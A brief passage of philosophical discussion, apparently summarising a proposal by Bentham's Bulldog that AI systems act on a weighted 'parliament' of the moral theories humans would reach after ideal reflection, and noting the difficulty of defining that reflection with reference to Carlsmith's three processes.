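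If there are no moral truths to find, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that the machines act on a compromise between the theories humans would reach after ideal reflection. If half of those humans would become totalists, for instance, totalism would get half the seats in a parliament of theories. The machines would then have to decide what counts as ideal reflection, and they would face the same difficulties with Carlsmith's three ways of choosing a process.
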